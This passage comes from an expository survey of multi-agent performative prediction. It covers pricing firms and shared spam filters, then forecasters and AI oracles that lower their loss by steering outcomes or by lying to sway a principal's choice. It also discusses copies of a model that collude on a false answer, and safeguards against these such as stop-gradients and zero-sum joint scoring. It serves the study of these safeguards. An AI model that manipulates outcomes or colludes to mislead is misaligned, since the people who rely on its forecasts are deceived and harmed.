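The chaotic funds do not contradict the theorem, because their fixed learning rate does not guarantee that average regret goes to zero. Over many rounds, the weight in the 28-fund example averages 0.7, the stable weight. But the mixture of deployed weights is not stable, because a fund would have had a lower average loss on the same data if it had always used 0.7.

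The weaker definition can also allow mixtures that are far from any stable model. The luxury-good firm has only one stable price, 0, where its loss is 0. Suppose it charges 40 with probability 8/9 and 0 with probability 1/9. Its average demand is about 53.3, and the best fixed price for that demand is about 26.7, with an expected loss of about −711. The mixture has the same expected loss, so it is stable under the weaker definition. It does almost as well as the optimal price of 40, where the loss is −800.

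Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show that a stable mixture can be converted into a single stable model under the older conditions that the loss is well-behaved and similar models produce similar data. For the luxury-good firm, any such conversion would have to end at a price of 0, because no other single price is stable.

No-regret methods may not find the better mixture either. If the firm starts at 40 and retrains on all its past records, its next prices are 30, 26.25 and about 24.1, and they keep falling towards 0. Its average regret goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but its loss approaches the highest loss any price can give.

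## What each agent must know to reach each profile

A firm that retrains uses only records from prices it has already charged, so the luxury-good firm could start at its best price and then move away from it. To do better than a stable profile, agents need to know more, and how much more depends on the profile they want to reach.

### Whose reactions an agent has to know

In the price example with a cross effect of 0.5, suppose both firms charge 42. Firm 1 needs only its average demand, 84, to work out that P_1 = 0 and that its price is stable. To work out its own influence, Q_1 = 42, it must also know that it loses one unit of demand for each unit it adds to its price. To work out the cross influence, R_1 = −21, it must also know that half of the lost demand goes to firm 2 and that firm 2 earns 42 on each unit.

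Firm 1 cannot learn R_1 from its own demand, however many prices it tries. In a hypothetical second market, firm 2's customers ignore firm 1's price, so firm 2's demand is 105 − x_2. Firm 1's demand follows the same formula in both markets, so any pair of prices gives it the same data. But at the total optimum, firm 1 charges 35 in the original market and 30 in the second. Firm 1's only evidence of which market it is in would be indirect, from how firm 2 changes its price.

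Agents that share their data and their loss function need to know less. If ten mapping apps deploy the same model, an app that knows its own influence, Q_i, can multiply it by nine to get R_i. In Piliouras and Yu's game, where funds' predictions push the price away from the predicted value, the funds can reach the total optimum without knowing Q_i, because the stable profile is the total optimum.

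Kehrenberg and colleagues rank methods for a single deployer by how much access to the distribution map they require. The lowest level is samples collected under models the deployer has tried, the next is a mathematical model of how the data shift, and the highest is a model of the full distribution. Retraining needs only samples, but they must be easy to get because it can take many rounds. With several agents, it also matters whose distribution map an agent knows, since firm 1 could have a perfect model of D_1 and still not know R_1.

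Zhong and colleagues aim for stable profiles partly because they think reaching a Nash profile requires knowing the distribution map. But agents can sometimes reach one with less knowledge if they experiment.

### Three methods for finding a Nash profile

Narang and colleagues analyse three methods in which every agent repeatedly adjusts its model to lower its own performative risk. Agent i therefore needs an estimate of P_i + Q_i, and the methods differ in where the agent gets that estimate.

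The first method uses only loss values. In each round, an agent changes its model by a small amount h in a random direction, deploys the changed model and records the loss. It multiplies the loss by the direction and by d/h, where d is the number of parameters, and uses the result as an estimate of the gradient. It then moves its model a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose firm 1 tries prices one unit above or below 42 while its rival charges 42. At 43 its expected loss is −1720, which gives a slope estimate of −1720. At 41 the loss is −1804, and because the direction is now −1, the estimate is +1804. The average is 42, which is exactly P_1 + Q_1. But each estimate is far off, and half of them have the wrong sign, so the firm has to take very small steps over many rounds.

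The second method assumes that each agent knows its own influence and that the data respond linearly:

z_i = noise + A_i·θ_i + (a linear function of the other agents' models).

Here A_i is agent i's own influence on its data, which is −1 for each pricing firm. At a data point, the agent calculates the slope of its loss with respect to the model and with respect to the data, then multiplies the second slope by A_i and adds the result to the first. For a firm that charges x_i and sees demand z_i, this gives (2x_i − z_i) + x_i. The firm doesn't need to know how its rival's price affects its demand, because z_i already includes that effect.

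If both firms start at 42 and step by a tenth of this slope, their average prices are 37.8, 35.1 and 33.3 in the next three rounds, and they approach the Nash price of 30.

In the third method, which is adaptive, each agent estimates A_i as it trains. In each round, the agents collect data at the current profile and at a second profile, where each agent has added random noise to its model. Each agent compares the two sets of data to improve its estimate of A_i and uses the latest estimate in its gradient steps.

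Narang and colleagues give rates for strongly monotone games (explained below). τ is the expected squared distance from the Nash profile that the agents will accept. The last column omits constants, which differ between the methods, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | What an agent knows about its own influence | Order of rounds needed | With d = 10 and τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial changes | Nothing | d²/τ² | 1,000,000 |
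| Gradient steps | Its exact value | 1/τ | 100 |
| Adaptive gradient steps | Nothing at first, then an estimate | d/τ | 1,000 |

The introduction to the 2022 preprint gives d/τ for the second method too. The two figures agree if the variance of the slope estimates grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Much of the adaptive method's advantage over trial changes comes from assuming that the data respond linearly. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish the sampling error in a fitted distribution map, which shrinks with more data, from the error of choosing the wrong kind of formula, which more data do not remove. A firm whose customers all leave at some threshold price could estimate its influence precisely from small price changes and still be badly wrong about the effect of a larger change.

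Experiments also lead to worse results while they last. At the Nash price of 30, a firm that tries 29 or 31 has an expected loss of −1798 instead of −1800. The firm gives up little to learn about demand, but a hospital or a lender that deploys a deliberately altered model may do greater harm to other people.

### Strong monotonicity

When an agent takes a small step against its slope, it lowers its own risk only if the others stay where they are. If they all move at once, their steps can lead them in circles or away from the Nash profile. Strong monotonicity rules this out. For any two profiles, we can multiply the change in each agent's model by the change in its slope P_i + Q_i. The game is strongly monotone if these products always add up to at least some positive constant times the squared distance between the profiles.

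For a single agent, strong monotonicity means that the performative risk is strongly convex. For several agents, it implies that there is at most one Nash profile and that sufficiently small simultaneous steps bring the agents closer to it. The two-firm price example is strongly monotone, with a constant of 3.5.

Narang and colleagues prove that a game is strongly monotone if it meets two requirements.

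- ρ, the number that had to be below one for retraining to converge, is below 1/2.
- The own influences are monotone. If the models being scored stay fixed while the deployed profile changes, the same sum of products, calculated from the Q_i alone, is never negative.

They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong but argue that weaker ones would not be enough. The luxury good, where ρ was 0.75, shows why ρ has to be below 1/2. For goods of this kind, the performative risk is concave when ρ is above 1/2, so small steps can only approach a minimum at an end of the price range, even though retraining still converges.

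The second requirement can fail even when ρ is zero. Suppose the clinic's reminders cost x² and raise attendance by 0.1x, as before, but an attendance of a is now worth 200a². The best level of effort for any fixed attendance is zero, so ρ = 0. But the performative risk is x² − 2x² = −x², which curves downwards because the benefit from further reminders grows faster than their cost.

Neither example shows that the requirements are necessary in every game. The game in the price example is strongly monotone, but ρ is 0.79, so the theorem does not apply. This happens because ρ does not depend on the direction in which demand reacts. The journal version of Narang and colleagues' paper, however, describes Nash profiles as computationally hard to find in general, because the games are not monotone.

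### Experiments that run at the same time

When several agents experiment at once, each agent's data depend on all of their changes. In the price example, suppose firm 1 raises its price by one unit to see how its demand responds. The increase alone lowers its demand by 1, but firm 1 will observe a drop of only 0.5 if its rival also raises its price by one unit, and a drop of 1.5 if the rival cuts its price by one unit.

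Narang and colleagues therefore assume that the agents draw their noise independently. When firm 1 raises its price, the rival's price is then as likely to be up as down, so the average over many trials is correct. The rival's changes still add variance, so firm 1 needs more trials than it would if the rival kept its price fixed.

Prices in real markets often move together for reasons such as holidays and shared costs. The table shows what each firm would conclude from comparing only its own price with its own demand, and the price at which both would settle if they acted on that conclusion.

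| How the two prices vary | Apparent loss of demand per unit of price | Resulting price at each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 30 (Nash profile) |
| Together | 0.5 | 35 (total optimum) |
| In opposite directions | 1.5 | 26.25 |

Ordinary retraining produces the same errors. When both firms started at a price of 0, their prices stayed equal in every round, and each firm's records fit the demand curve 105 − 0.5x. When they started at 52 and 32, their prices always added up to 84, and the records fit 147 − 1.5x. In either case, a firm couldn't detect the error from the fit, because its records would deviate from the curve only by noise.

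Firms whose prices move together reach the total optimum here only because they are identical. Firm 1 has measured how the rival's price affects firm 1, and this equals the effect of firm 1's price on the rival. If the two effects differed, the firms would generally settle at a different profile.

A firm that can observe its rival's price could estimate each price's effect by including both prices in its calculation. This fails if the prices always move in lockstep, because no amount of data can then separate their effects. The firms could also take turns experimenting, with one keeping its price fixed while the other changes its own, but they would have to coordinate.

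### Agents that must agree on one model

Some agents coordinate anyway because they want to share a model. The agents studied by Li and colleagues could be regional email servers that train a common spam filter, or hospitals that pool what they learn from patient records. Each agent's users react only to the model that this agent deploys. The aim is to minimise

the average over all agents of PR_i(θ_i), subject to θ_i = θ_j for every pair of linked agents.

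The links form a connected network, so all the agents have to end up with the same model. Minimising this objective gives the total optimum among common models. Because that can be hard, Li and colleagues look instead for the stable common model, which has the lowest average loss of any common model on the data it produces.

In each round, every agent deploys its current model and collects one data point from its own users. It then averages its model with those of its neighbours and takes a gradient step that treats the data as fixed. The agents exchange models but no user data, and none of them needs to know that its users react.

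Li and colleagues prove that exactly one stable common model exists if the average sensitivity of the agents' data, ε_avg, is below γ/β. γ is the curvature of the loss, and β is the rate at which its slope changes with the data. They also show that the threshold is tight, because repeated retraining of the common model diverges on some problems where ε_avg is at or above it.

Only the agents' average sensitivity matters because they fit one model to all their data. Suppose two forecasters issue forecasts θ_1 and θ_2 of outcomes with means 10 + 1.2θ_1 and 10 + 0.4θ_2, and each has a loss of half its squared error. If forecaster 1 starts at 0 and retrains alone, its forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, growing without limit. If the two share a forecast θ, retraining sets the next forecast to the average outcome across both, 10 + 0.8θ, and the forecasts converge to 50. Li and colleagues describe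 agents with less sensitive users as mediators that keep the others from diverging.

They compare their condition with that of Narang and colleagues, which for n equally sensitive agents requires a sensitivity below γ/(β√n). With 25 agents, that is five times stricter than theirs. But the factor of five comes from the older theorem and has little to do with consensus. When agents affect only their own data, Mahrous and Di Pietro's reflexivity matrix is diagonal, and separate retraining converges if every agent's sensitivity is below γ/β. Consensus requires only the average sensitivity to be below γ/β, which is the same condition if all agents are equally sensitive.

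Li and colleagues tested the theory with 25 simulated agents on a ring, each estimating a mean that shifts with its own estimate. The mean is 10 without any reaction, and the threshold for ε_avg is 1. When ε_avg was 0.9, the agents approached the stable estimate of 100. Over t rounds, their squared distance from it fell in proportion to 1/t, and their squared disagreement in proportion to 1/t². When one agent with a sensitivity of 1.01 had no link to the others, its loss grew without limit. The whole network diverged when ε_avg was 1.01, 1.05 or 1.1.

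No stable estimate exists when the average is exactly 1, but they are wrong to say that none exists above 1. At 1.1, an estimate of −100 meets the definition because it produces an average outcome of 10 − 110 = −100. Retraining moves estimates away from −100, so the simulation still diverges.

A second experiment used 4601 emails from a public dataset, with 48 features each. Each of 25 servers had 138 emails for training, and the simulated users changed their features in response to their own server's filter. The servers approached a common stable filter at average sensitivities of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The filter's accuracy on reacting users fell as the sensitivity rose, but was higher than the accuracy of a filter trained on emails from before anyone reacted. The reactions followed an assumed formula, so the experiment tests the procedure more than how spammers behave.

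The common model need not be a stable profile in the usual multi-agent sense, nor a Nash profile, nor a total optimum. With the two forecasters, a shared forecast of 50 leads to outcomes of 70 and 30, so each would prefer a different forecast if it could choose alone. The stable shared forecast of 50 doesn't minimise the restricted objective either. Its total loss apart from noise is 400, compared with 80 at a shared forecast of 10, where the outcomes are 22 and 14.

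### Partial cooperation

*Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* covers agents that cooperate only partly. One network links agents that cooperate while they train, and another determines whose models affect whose data. The paper gives sufficient conditions for a stable profile and for a Nash profile, and relates their existence to how strongly the agents cooperate. It also relates how a change in the data affects each agent's model to that agent's centrality in the network. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, the paper derives a necessary and sufficient spectral condition for the case of squared errors and linear reactions.

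Suppose each of the two forecasters adds a penalty to its own loss, equal to s/2 times the squared difference between their forecasts, where s is the strength of cooperation. Each then retrains while holding the data and the other's forecast fixed. In this example, retraining converges exactly when s is above 0.3. Below that, the penalty pulls forecaster 1 towards forecaster 2 too weakly to stop forecaster 1's forecasts from diverging.

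| Arrangement | Forecasts | Average outcomes | Total loss apart from noise and penalty | Does retraining reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | −50 and 16.7 | −50 and 16.7 | 0 | No |
| Partial cooperation, s = 1 | 92.9 and 64.3 | 121.4 and 35.7 | 816 | Yes |
| One common stable forecast | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 | 400 | Yes |
| Best common forecast | 10 and 10 | 22 and 14 | 80 | No |

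Without cooperation, both forecasts in the first row are exactly right, so together they are a stable profile, a Nash profile and a total optimum. With cooperation, the forecasters can reach a profile by retraining, but its loss is much larger. Partial cooperation does worse than full agreement in this example.

The training procedure in *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* also finds a stable profile, whose definition accounts for the agents' cooperation. The paper studies the Nash profile too, but the procedure does not find it. Agents that share models while they train still treat the data as fixed, so they leave out Q_i and R_i.

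To reach a total optimum, the agents would have to share their losses as well. Suppose the two pricing firms both charge 42 and firm 1 tries prices of 43 and 41, but both firms record the sum of their losses. The totals are −3505 and −3547, and half the difference is 21. This equals P_1 + Q_1 + R_1, so firm 1 would know to cut its price more cautiously than if it looked only at its own losses. The firms don't need to know where the lost customers go, but each has to disclose its losses truthfully, and both have to agree to minimize the sum.

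### What an auditor could certify

An outside auditor also needs more information to check some conditions than others. Suppose five agents each choose among ten models. To check stability, the auditor needs data only from the profile already in use. To check the Nash condition by direct comparison, the auditor would have to see 45 other profiles, one for each of the nine alternatives open to each agent. To check a total optimum the same way, the auditor would have to see all 99,999 other profiles.

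The auditor can check stability one agent at a time, by refitting each model to that agent's data and comparing the losses. No agent has to reveal its data to the others, but all the data must come from the same profile. If a rival changed its price halfway through the month, the month's average demand mixes demand from two profiles. With finite samples, the auditor can only certify that each model is within some margin of the best one.

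A single trial refutes the claim that a profile is Nash if one agent lowers its expected loss by changing only its own model. Unsuccessful trials are weaker evidence for the claim, because an untested model might still do better. If the auditor knows that each agent's performative risk is convex in its own model, the auditor only needs to show that no small change to any one agent's model lowers that agent's risk.

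A firm that knows a limit on how strongly the data react to its model can also rule out some models without deploying them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a search method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such a limit. After one deployment, the firm can calculate the loss of any other model on the resulting data, and the limit bounds how much that loss could change if the firm deployed that model.

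Suppose both firms charge 30 and the auditor knows only that one unit of price changes a firm's own demand by at most one unit. At a price of 25, a firm's loss on current demand is −1625. Demand could rise by at most 5 units, worth 25 each, so the actual loss could be no lower than −1750, which is worse than the −1800 at a price of 30. The same calculation rules out every price below 30. It doesn't rule out a price of 45, where the loss on current demand is −2025. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence that customers would leave at the higher price.

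To check a claim that a profile is the total optimum, the auditor needs all the agents' losses, an agreed way of weighing them, and knowledge of what happens when several agents change models at once. The auditor could again refute the claim with a single better profile. To confirm it without extensive trials, the auditor would need a known lower limit on the losses. Such a limit may be available for forecasters whose predictions match the average outcomes exactly, if nothing they deploy can change the remaining noise. This shortcut doesn't work for firms that minimise a loss based on revenue, because a perfect forecast of demand at today's prices doesn't show how much they could earn at other prices.

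## Forecasters that gain by making the outcome predictable

A forecast can match the true probability of an event and still have a high loss, because the event is uncertain. If people react to forecasts, a forecaster may achieve a lower loss by making the event more predictable than by predicting it accurately. Some machine learning researchers treat such steering as part of good performance, while some AI safety researchers want forecasters that have no reason to steer.

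### A yes-or-no event

Suppose n forecasters each state a probability q_i that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Backers see the average forecast, and a high one encourages them, so the true probability is

p = 0.5 + k(average q − 0.5),

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly backers react. The outcome counts as 1 if the campaign succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under squared error, forecaster i's expected loss is

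p(1 − p) + (p − q_i)².

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, and (p − q_i)² is the cost of stating the wrong probability.

In a stable profile, every forecaster states the true probability. This requires p − 0.5 = k(p − 0.5), so p = 0.5 and everyone states 0.5. Each forecaster's loss is then 0.25, all of it from variance, which is at its maximum for a yes-or-no event. Retraining reaches this profile because each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by k.

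Now suppose k = 0.6 and everyone states 1. The true probability rises to 0.8, so the forecasts are wrong by 0.2, but each forecaster's loss falls to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. If everyone states 0, the true probability is 0.2 and the loss is again 0.2. Forecasters can therefore reduce their squared error just as much by pushing the campaign towards failure as by pushing it towards success.

Piliouras and Yu's equivalence result for squared error does not apply here, because it assumes that forecasts leave the noise unchanged.

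### Two thresholds for steering

Write u_i for q_i − 0.5, the distance of a forecast from one half. Forecaster i's loss simplifies to

0.25 + u_i² − 2k·u_i·(average u).

For any given average, the total loss is lowest when all the forecasts are equal. With a common distance u, each forecaster's loss is 0.25 + (1 − 2k)u². If k is below 1/2, the loss is lowest at u = 0, so the stable profile is the total optimum. If k is above 1/2, the loss falls as u moves away from zero, and the total optimum has all forecasters stating 0 or all stating 1.

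The threshold for a Nash profile is different because each forecaster counts only its own loss. At a common distance u, the three parts of the slope are

P_i = 2(1 − k)u,

Q_i = −2ku/n,

R_i = −2(n − 1)ku/n.

When u is positive, P_i is positive because the forecast is too high for the current data, and Q_i and R_i are negative because a higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence considers P_i + Q_i = 2(1 − k − k/n)u, which changes sign at k = n/(n + 1).

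This threshold also holds when the forecasts differ. With two or more forecasters, forecaster i's best u_i is k(n − 1)/(n − 2k) times the average u of the others, unless that would put the forecast below 0 or above 1. If k is below n/(n + 1), this factor is below one, so whichever forecaster is furthest from 0.5 would gain by moving closer, and the only Nash profile is 0.5 for everyone. Above the threshold, that profile is still Nash, but so are the two extremes. For a lone forecaster, the threshold is 1/2, and above it 0.5 is the worst choice.

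At k = 0.6, a lone forecaster therefore gains by steering, but two separate forecasters do not.

| Forecasts | True probability | Forecaster 1's loss | Forecaster 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.875 and 1 | 0.7625 | 0.194 | 0.238 |

If only forecaster 1 raises its forecast to 1, its loss rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Both would gain if they agreed to move to 1 together, but neither would want to keep to the agreement. Forecaster 1 could cut its forecast to 0.875 and leave forecaster 2 with most of the inaccuracy. If they then took turns choosing their best replies, each reply would be three quarters as far from 0.5 as the rival's forecast, and both forecasts would converge back to 0.5.

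### Why more forecasters steer less

A forecaster that overstates the probability bears the full loss from its inaccuracy, but its effect on the event is only 1/n as large as a lone forecaster's. The other n − 1 forecasters get the rest of the benefit, as with the ten mapping apps. As each forecaster's influence shrinks, the threshold for steering rises from 1/2 with one forecaster to 2/3 with two and about 0.91 with ten.

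Dilution depends on the number of separate decision-makers, not the number of models. If one company deploys ten models and trains them to minimise their combined loss, the company steers once k exceeds 1/2, just as a lone forecaster would. If m of the n forecasters act together and the others stay at 0.5, the group gains by steering once k exceeds n/(2m). With ten forecasters and k = 0.6, at least nine would have to act together.

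In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson prove a more general version for a simplified prediction market. Traders submit forecasts, and the event reacts to the average forecast, weighted by each trader's capital. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most the product of the trader's weight in that average, the strength of the reaction, and a factor that depends on the scoring rule. For squared error, this factor is the distance of the trader's forecast from 0.5.

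For example, suppose the true probability is 0.42 plus 0.3 times the market forecast, so an accurate market forecast would be 0.6. If one trader has 90% of the capital and many tiny traders share the rest, the large trader states about 0.66. The true probability is then about 0.617, which the tiny traders state almost exactly. The market forecast, which averages the traders' forecasts weighted by capital, is about 0.655, so it is less accurate than the tiny traders' forecasts.

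### Proper scoring rules when forecasts have effects

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, provided that the forecast cannot affect the event. Squared error is proper, as is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that no strictly proper rule (one where only the true probability gets the best expected score) guarantees accuracy when forecasts can affect the event. Under any such rule, accurate forecasts score better in expectation at some probabilities than at others, which gives the forecaster a reason to change the event's probability.

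A forecaster can gain by giving an inaccurate forecast even when the outcome reacts only weakly to it. In the crowdfunding example, a lone forecaster is accurate when k is below 1/2, but only because the variance p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5 and is flat there, so a small change in the probability barely reduces the loss. Suppose the true probability is 0.42 + 0.3q when the forecast is q. The accurate forecast is then 0.6, with a loss of 0.24. If the forecaster states 0.675, the true probability becomes 0.6225 and the loss falls slightly, to about 0.238.

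The same paper proves that if the reaction is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely inaccurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In the paper's simulations of 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting distribution was 0.10.

When there are only two outcomes and the principal (the person who asks for the forecast) knows a limit on the strength of the reaction, some proper rule keeps the error below any chosen level. But the penalty for a given error then varies enormously with the probability, and might be large near 2/3 and almost zero near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

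Perdomo sees the same gap as an argument for steering. In his example, the true probability always stays within 0.01 of the forecast. A forecast close to 0.5 has a loss of about 0.25, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of only 0.01. He argues that good prediction therefore requires influencing the outcome as well as matching it. This is persuasive only if a low loss means a good result. If the event is a student's graduation, steering the student towards dropping out reduces squared error as much as steering them towards a degree. Perdomo mentions that a developer could choose a loss that directly rewards the desired outcome, but the developer then has to specify which outcomes are desirable.

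The danger is clearer in the bank-run example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability q of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once published. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have a squared-error loss of 0.09. But a forecast that a run is certain has the lowest loss, 0.054, because publishing it makes the probability of a run about 95%.

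### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Some safety researchers hope to get useful work from powerful AI systems that only answer questions, often called oracles. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that an oracle which maximises its accuracy could push the world towards more predictable states, with human extinction as the worst case. Hudson suggests this could happen even if developers didn't deliberately train for it. The model might search internally for the best-scoring forecast, or competition might remove models with worse scores. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer outcomes once it recognises that its new forecasts affect them.

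One proposed safeguard is a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant when computing the slope of the loss. Treutlein and Hudson apply it to the probability of the event, so training keeps P_i and leaves out Q_i.

Suppose a lone forecaster with k = 0.6 states 0.7, which makes the true probability 0.62. The full slope is −0.08, so training on it raises the forecast, eventually to 1. With the stop-gradient, the slope is 2(0.7 − 0.62) = 0.16, so training lowers the forecast towards 0.5.

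For strictly proper scoring rules, Treutlein and Hudson show that a forecast is stable exactly when it is accurate after publication. They also prove that training with small steps converges to such a forecast from nearby starting points if, at that forecast, the true probability rises by less than one unit for each unit the forecast rises. The result is local, so it doesn't show which accurate forecast the training will reach from further away.

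Ordinary training on recorded outcomes includes a stop-gradient, because the software treats each outcome as a fixed number. Other common methods lack one. For example, if a developer publishes forecasts at random, estimates the average loss of each and keeps the one with the lowest average, the procedure selects 0 or 1 at k = 0.6. A developer can also undo the effect of the stop-gradient by accident. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of an automated search that compares training methods by their accumulated losses. It favours methods that steer the outcome, because steering lowers the loss.

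*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules against both routes. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions by comparing errors measured after deployment. The predictor can learn how people would react to a forecast, but no training signal flows back through the published forecast. Researchers who later observe the forecast's consequences can add them only to the dataset for a new training run.

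Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with similar training losses, and the second is a measure of how much training could increase that share. They argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which nothing in training rewards. The theorem does not prove that the two numbers are small. It also covers only one predictor, and they leave interacting predictors to future work.

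### Scores that forecasters can win only from each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules change the incentive instead of the training signal. The principal asks at least two forecasters what would happen under each available action, then picks an action. Since each forecast assumes a particular action, it cannot be wrong merely because it changed the principal's decision. But a forecaster can still lie to influence which action the principal takes.

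Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the principal takes A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the forecaster claims A has only a 20% chance, the principal takes B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.562. The lie is not exposed because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure both that the principal always takes the best action and that the forecast for it is honest.

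Hudson's rule subtracts the average score of the other forecasters:

joint score of i = score of i − average score of the others.

The joint scores always add up to zero. If the principal takes an action with a more predictable outcome, the ordinary scores of equally accurate forecasters all improve by the same amount, so their joint scores don't change.

The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action and that the principal is "optimistic", meaning that it judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it. Under these assumptions, the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all the forecasts for that action are correct. Hudson first shows that every forecaster's expected joint score is zero in equilibrium, then rules out two kinds of lie.

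1. Suppose a forecaster overstates a bad action so much that the principal takes it. Another forecaster could tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the principal looks only at the most favourable forecast. The honest forecaster would then have a positive score, so this is not an equilibrium.
2. Suppose a forecaster understates the best action. Another could state its true probability, which would lead the principal to take it, and would again have a positive score.

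In the example, if both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance, both score zero. Either could gain about 0.223 by telling the truth about A.

Zero-sum scoring also removes the incentive to steer in the crowdfunding example, although Hudson's theorem does not cover that case. With two forecasters, the difference between their losses is (1 − k)(u_1² − u_2²), so each does best at 0.5 whatever the other states. At k = 0.8, ordinary scoring has a Nash equilibrium in which both state 1. Under zero-sum scoring, either could gain by moving from there to 0.5, because its ordinary loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 while the other's would rise from 0.1 to 0.3.

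Hudson proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve the guarantee about the best action only if it is zero-sum, and concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The guarantee is weaker for actions that the principal does not take, since forecasters gain nothing by being accurate about them. The principal can fix this by always choosing an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, but then a tiny disagreement could lead the principal to take a terrible action.

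The actions must also be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what the professor orders. Hudson shows that the principal can search a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. Training deliberately included the effect of forecasts on the principal's choice. Without joint scoring, models became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the principal's results kept improving.

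In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. As expected, scoring a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as a stop-gradient, because the two scores are identical and changing the action cannot change their difference. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and further. These results show the method can work when developers know the true probabilities and can score every forecast, but Hudson did not test it on real-world data.

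### Private information and collusion

The assumption that all forecasters know the same probabilities matters. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts is also safe when there are two fully informed forecasters and the principal's preferences are consistent in a standard sense. Suppose instead that the principal averages the forecasts but forecaster 2 knows nothing and states 50% for both actions. If forecaster 1 is honest, the principal takes A and both forecasters score zero. If forecaster 1 claims a 20% chance for A, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the principal takes B. Forecaster 1 then gains about 0.131, because it can predict B better than forecaster 2 can. A forecaster can therefore gain again by steering the principal, this time towards actions it can predict better than its competitor. In Hudson's simulation, small differences between forecasts did not cause this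 problem, but extending the theory to private information remains open.

Zero-sum scores also limit collusion. The forecasters cannot gain as a group, because their scores add up to zero whatever they forecast. Hudson finds that letting groups of forecasters coordinate can help. When a principal averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters, a single honest forecaster may be unable to correct a false consensus, but all except one can correct it by acting together.

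This protection assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. If they share some other goal, they can agree on a lie and all still score zero. Two copies of one model that always give the same answer also score zero whatever they say. The scores alone therefore give them no reason to be honest unless each copy treats the other's answer as fixed when it chooses its own.

### Choosing among accurate forecasts

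Even a forecaster with no incentive to steer the outcome may have to choose between several accurate forecasts. In the bank-run example, training with a stop-gradient and small steps leads to a forecast of 0.1 from any start below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any start above it. Both forecasts are accurate, but the starting point determines whether the chance of a run is 10% or 90%. Treutlein and Hudson consider stop-gradients safer mainly when the only accurate forecast is safe, or when a randomly chosen accurate forecast probably would be.

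Bengio and colleagues would have separate software choose the forecast using published, auditable criteria, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted harm. If no forecast would be accurate after publication, the software could release one that would be nearly accurate. The choice of forecast would still steer the outcome, but people could inspect the rule used to make it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries that when several forecasts would each be accurate once announced, a capable system could learn to exploit its freedom to choose among them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be accurate once announced. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted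 on any subset of it, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. A theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the system can report that set without having to choose.

The rule removes the system's discretion, but its result depends on what would happen without an answer. In Heitzig's example, the startup's chance of success without an answer would be 0.4. The smallest set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because reactions that start from 0.4 lower the chance. A variant that must include every accurate forecast gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which favours no accurate forecast over another but tells the founder little. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

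Another option is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The forecast then has no effect on the event, so it cannot fulfil itself. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong situation, since the founder will read the answer and act on it. In the startup example, the system would report 0.4, which is not one of the three forecasts that would remain accurate after she read them.

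## What parties that deploy side by side can do, and who else is affected

In the price example, neither firm can reach the total optimum by changing only its own price. The two firms could agree to change their prices together, or an authority could change what each of them pays. Whether either option helps depends on how the firms choose their prices and whether the effects on customers are counted too.

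### Charges and subsidies

With a cross effect of 0.5, both firms charge 35 at the total optimum. If an authority makes each firm pay t for every unit of its price, the slope of the firm's loss increases by t.

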